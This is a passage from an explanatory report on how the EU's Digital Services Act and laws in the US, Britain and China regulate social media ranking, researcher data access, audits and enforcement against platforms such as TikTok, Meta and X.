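Article 27 covers smaller platforms too. Companies must explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, which criteria matter most in choosing what a user sees and why some matter more than others. They need not list every parameter, according to the law firm Freshfields, and Article 27 does not require them to disclose ranking weights. A company could say that it favours posts likely to draw replies because replies show strong interest, without telling users whether a reply counts for one and a half likes or ten. In the earlier example of the job news and the political attack, that difference determines which post ranks first.

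Under Article 34, the largest platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including those from their algorithms. The categories Peers lists include illegal content, harm to human rights, harm to minors and to people's well-being, and negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". Article 35 requires the platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks. Those measures can include changing the ranking.

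Neither article mentions polarisation. It could count as an effect on civic discourse, but the DSA provides no measure of it and sets no limit, so each company largely decides whether and how to look for it.

Audits under Article 37 check whether a platform has met its obligations. The platform hires the auditor, who gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation.

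Article 38 lets users avoid personalised ranking. Each recommender system must have at least one option that does not use profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed would normally qualify. A list of the most popular posts in the country might also qualify, although it would still reward engagement.

Companies have little reason to make a feed without profiling attractive. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose such a feed easily and keep it, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning them to the profiled one. Meta said it would appeal. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) take a similar position. They say platforms should present the two options equally, avoid nudging users towards profiling, and stop collecting data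 to profile them while they use the non-profiled feed. This protects privacy and choice, but the experiments on Facebook and Instagram give little reason to expect it to reduce polarisation within a few months.

Under Article 40, regulators can demand data and explanations of how the algorithms work. Researchers can ask platforms for data that are already public, such as posts and their share counts, and approved researchers can also ask for non-public data. This vetted researcher access is potentially the most useful part of the law for studying ranking. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of what researchers may request, including records of what individual users saw and reacted to, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests.

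### One request for TikTok's data

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application for TikTok data that Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi made on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that TikTok's existing research tool did not supply, and for non-public material such as user reports and internal moderation guidelines.

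They sent the application to the Dutch regulator, which could give only a non-binding opinion. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, made the decision because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. It rejected the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days after they sent it.

The application failed on five of seven points. The team had not proved that they were eligible researchers, shown in enough detail that they were free of commercial interests, or shown that they could keep the data secure. They had also not justified the data and periods they asked for, or explained what they could publish without exposing personal information. All three members worked at universities, but they failed to prove their eligibility because they had sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept.

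Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves. They applied before the regulators had published guidance, and treated the form like a grant application when it was a legal procedure that a company could challenge in court. But two of the team had taken part in a pilot project on this kind of access. If they could misjudge what the regulator wanted, a researcher without a university's lawyers and security staff has little chance of succeeding.

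TikTok never had to respond because the application did not succeed. If it had, the Irish regulator would have sent the company a "reasoned request" stating which data to provide, how and by when. TikTok would then have had 15 days to ask for changes, either because it did not have the data or because sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Commercial interests alone do not justify a refusal, though they can lead to stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to use a secure system. The regulator would have had another 15 days to decide, and TikTok could then have asked for mediation.

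If every stage took the maximum time, the procedure would last 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, excluding extensions and court cases. Researchers who began an application just after an election could easily wait a year for their first data, because they would also need time to prepare the application and the company would need time to extract the records.

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said the same week that no researcher had yet obtained data (Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). By mid-September, regulators had not approved any applications for non-public data, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research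 institute GESIS, reported by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

The novelty of the system can't fully explain this. Eighty working days from 19 May ended around 10 September, so all 49 applicants should have had a decision by the time of Weller's talk, unless the regulators had given themselves extra time, which the rules allow. Weller said that regulators often go through several rounds of questions with applicants.

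The route to public data has worked better, but unevenly. According to Bruns, X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three-quarters. But approval does not guarantee good data. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe TikTok's research tool as incomplete and full of bugs, and in October 2025 the Commission made a preliminary finding against the company over researchers' access.

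### What the auditors concluded

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, using an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG, counts 19 negative overall opinions among the 21 audits published in late 2025. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. But 79% of the auditors' opinions on individual obligations were positive without comments, and only 6% were negative, down from 11% the year before.

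The two figures are compatible because a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. If an audit covered 30 obligations and platforms had an independent 6% chance of failing each one, 84% would fail at least one (1 − 0.94³⁰). The overall opinion is therefore a very poor measure of how well a platform behaves.

The percentages also don't show whether auditors approved of a platform's ranking, since they cover everything from complaints to advertising. A positive opinion on Article 27 means the company has adequately explained its main ranking criteria, and one on Article 38 means it offers the required alternative. A platform could pass both even if its default feed doubled the share of hostile posts. The risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 deal more directly with a feed's effects, and Compact lists reducing systemic risks among the areas where problems persist.

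Auditors are at least willing to contradict the companies that pay them. Pornhub has refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and judged the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). FTI had an explicit official demand to judge the site against, which it would not have when assessing out-group hostility.

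### Fines and findings

To enforce the rules, the Commission can request information, open a formal investigation and issue preliminary findings. The company may reply to those findings before the Commission can make a final decision and impose a fine. A company can also end a case by making binding commitments.

| Date | Company | Action | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Fine of €120 million | Advertising records, verification badges, researchers' access to public data |
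| February 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Addictive design |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Protection of minors' accounts |
| July 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Addictive design |
| July 2026 | X | Remedies accepted | The breaches behind the fine |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Repeated recommendation of harmful themes |
| December 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Scam advertisements |

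The fine on X was the first under the DSA, and it did not concern ranking. Musk responded by calling for the abolition of the EU. X nevertheless proposed remedies, which the EU accepted on 15 July 2026 (Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026)). On the same day, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase. The two announcements may be connected, but the fine did not require X to release its ranking code.

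A separate inquiry does cover X's recommender system. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents about the system and to preserve records of future changes to it. A year later the European Commission (2026) extended the inquiry and opened another into X's use of Grok. The recommender inquiry is the case most likely to bear on political content, but by early November 2026 it had produced no finding on engagement ranking. Officials said then that their new case against TikTok was the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

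That case concerns videos about sadness, isolation and body image, which may be harmful when someone watches hundreds of them, even if each is harmless alone. The Commission says TikTok's attempts to vary the feed don't work, refreshing it helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" loses its effect after a while. It wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of how long they watch.

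Applying the same change to politics might not make TikTok users less hostile to each other. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences contained less out-group hostility, but it did not significantly change how readers felt about the other side.

Martin reports that investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said the investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", which supports the view that data on what users see matter more than code. But the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't learn to pass the tests, which also prevents outsiders from repeating them. The findings of February 2026 were still unpublished in early March, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

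TikTok told Gizmodo that the February findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless", and called those of November "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026)). The company has not yet faced a final decision. The November finding was the fifth preliminary one against it since the investigation began in February 2024 (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026)), and TikTok settled the one on advertising with binding commitments.

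The July finding against Meta concerns infinite scrolling and autoplay on Facebook and Instagram and their effects on users' mental health, including children's (Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026)). The Commission has also been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024, but had made no finding on them by November 2026.

One final decision has faulted a recommender system. The Commission fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million, partly because it had not properly assessed how its recommendations spread illegal products (datalawgy, in *DSA tracker #10*). It helped the Commission's case that EU law already defined which products were illegal, whereas most divisive posts are lawful.

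None of these actions is about polarisation. Eating disorders and compulsive use are easier for a regulator to prove because doctors can testify about them, while experiments on ranking and affective polarisation have found small or null effects. Regulators may also find it safer to protect children than to appear to be judging political speech. The Commission's next step, the KIDS Act it proposed in September 2026, also focuses on children and would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to them.

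### The United States, Britain and China

The United States has no comparable federal law. Congress has not passed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which Senator Chris Coons and colleagues announced in 2021 and reintroduced in 2023. The bill would make large platforms share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. It would also protect researchers and journalists who collect public data themselves.

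Some US states have passed disclosure laws, but the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, has constrained them. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express views on contested political subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them. X has also sued over a similar law in New York.

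The California case was about moderation, so it does not settle whether a state can require platforms to disclose ranking weights. A law requiring that may be easier to defend, because a weight is a fact about a product. A law requiring a platform to report how often it shows "divisive" posts would look more like California's, since the company would first have to say which posts it considered divisive.

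*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) left another question open. The Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It expressly did not decide whether the same applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to user behaviour, so a feed ranked purely by engagement might receive less protection. But few large platforms run a feed that clearly fits that description, because they also demote spam, rule-breaking posts and much else.

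A law Minnesota passed in 2024, due to take effect in July 2025, requires platforms to publish information about how they assess content quality and about product experiments on 1,000 or more users.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers write regulations requiring platforms to supply information for research into online safety, but access itself has been slower to follow. In September 2026 an expert taskforce concluded that researchers still faced significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Boutopoulou (2026), the taskforce report's lead author, points out in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that data have become harder to get just as governments intervene more. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.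 Without new access, outsiders may be unable to tell whether Britain's safety measures work.

China requires more disclosure to the state. Under rules in force since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion must register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They submit a self-assessment and a description of each algorithm's type and purpose. A public registry gives a short, general summary of how each algorithm works, but not its weights or any measure of its effects. Users also have a right to turn off personalised recommendations, much as in the EU.

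The same Chinese rules require companies to promote "mainstream" values, so the regulator supervises political content as well as the technology. This gives a real example to critics who worry that inspection can become a tool of censorship. Officials get detailed information through the registry, but too little is public for anyone else to see how they use it.

### What outsiders have learned

The DSA's clearest result so far is written admissions and judgements that companies previously had no duty to publish. In its 2025 risk report, TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeatedly watching permitted videos can harm their well-being. It rates such "online engagement risks" as medium-high in severity and likely to occur, and rates the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium.

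These details let outsiders criticise the company's reasoning. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows that TikTok supports the medium rating partly with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules. But its main safeguard spaces out similar videos that don't break the rules, so the removal figures don't show whether that safeguard works. TikTok's report also gives a single rating to a category that includes overuse and social comparison, and gives little information about how often users get one similar video after another. Readers can see that the evidence is weak, but they can't provide better evidence themselves.

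Regulators can learn more from the same reports because they also have internal documents. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the risk from scam advertisements remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta will find it hard to claim it didn't know about a risk it had described in all four.

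Outsiders have learned much less about division. Scott and Jahangir compare 12 services' 2026 filings on four recurring topics: age checks, generative AI, scams and the guidelines on minors. They caution that the filings do not show whether companies are keeping users safe. Platforms redact important figures, and the catalogues in which they must list the data available to researchers are still superficial, according to Bruns. Public measurements of how often ranked feeds show hostile posts still come mainly from browser extensions, test accounts and the occasional study that a company allows.

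A single successful request could change this. Researchers may request the results of platforms' tests of new ranking weights. If a company's records included even a rough classifier score for toxicity, a researcher could ask how each change in the weights altered the share of toxic posts people saw.
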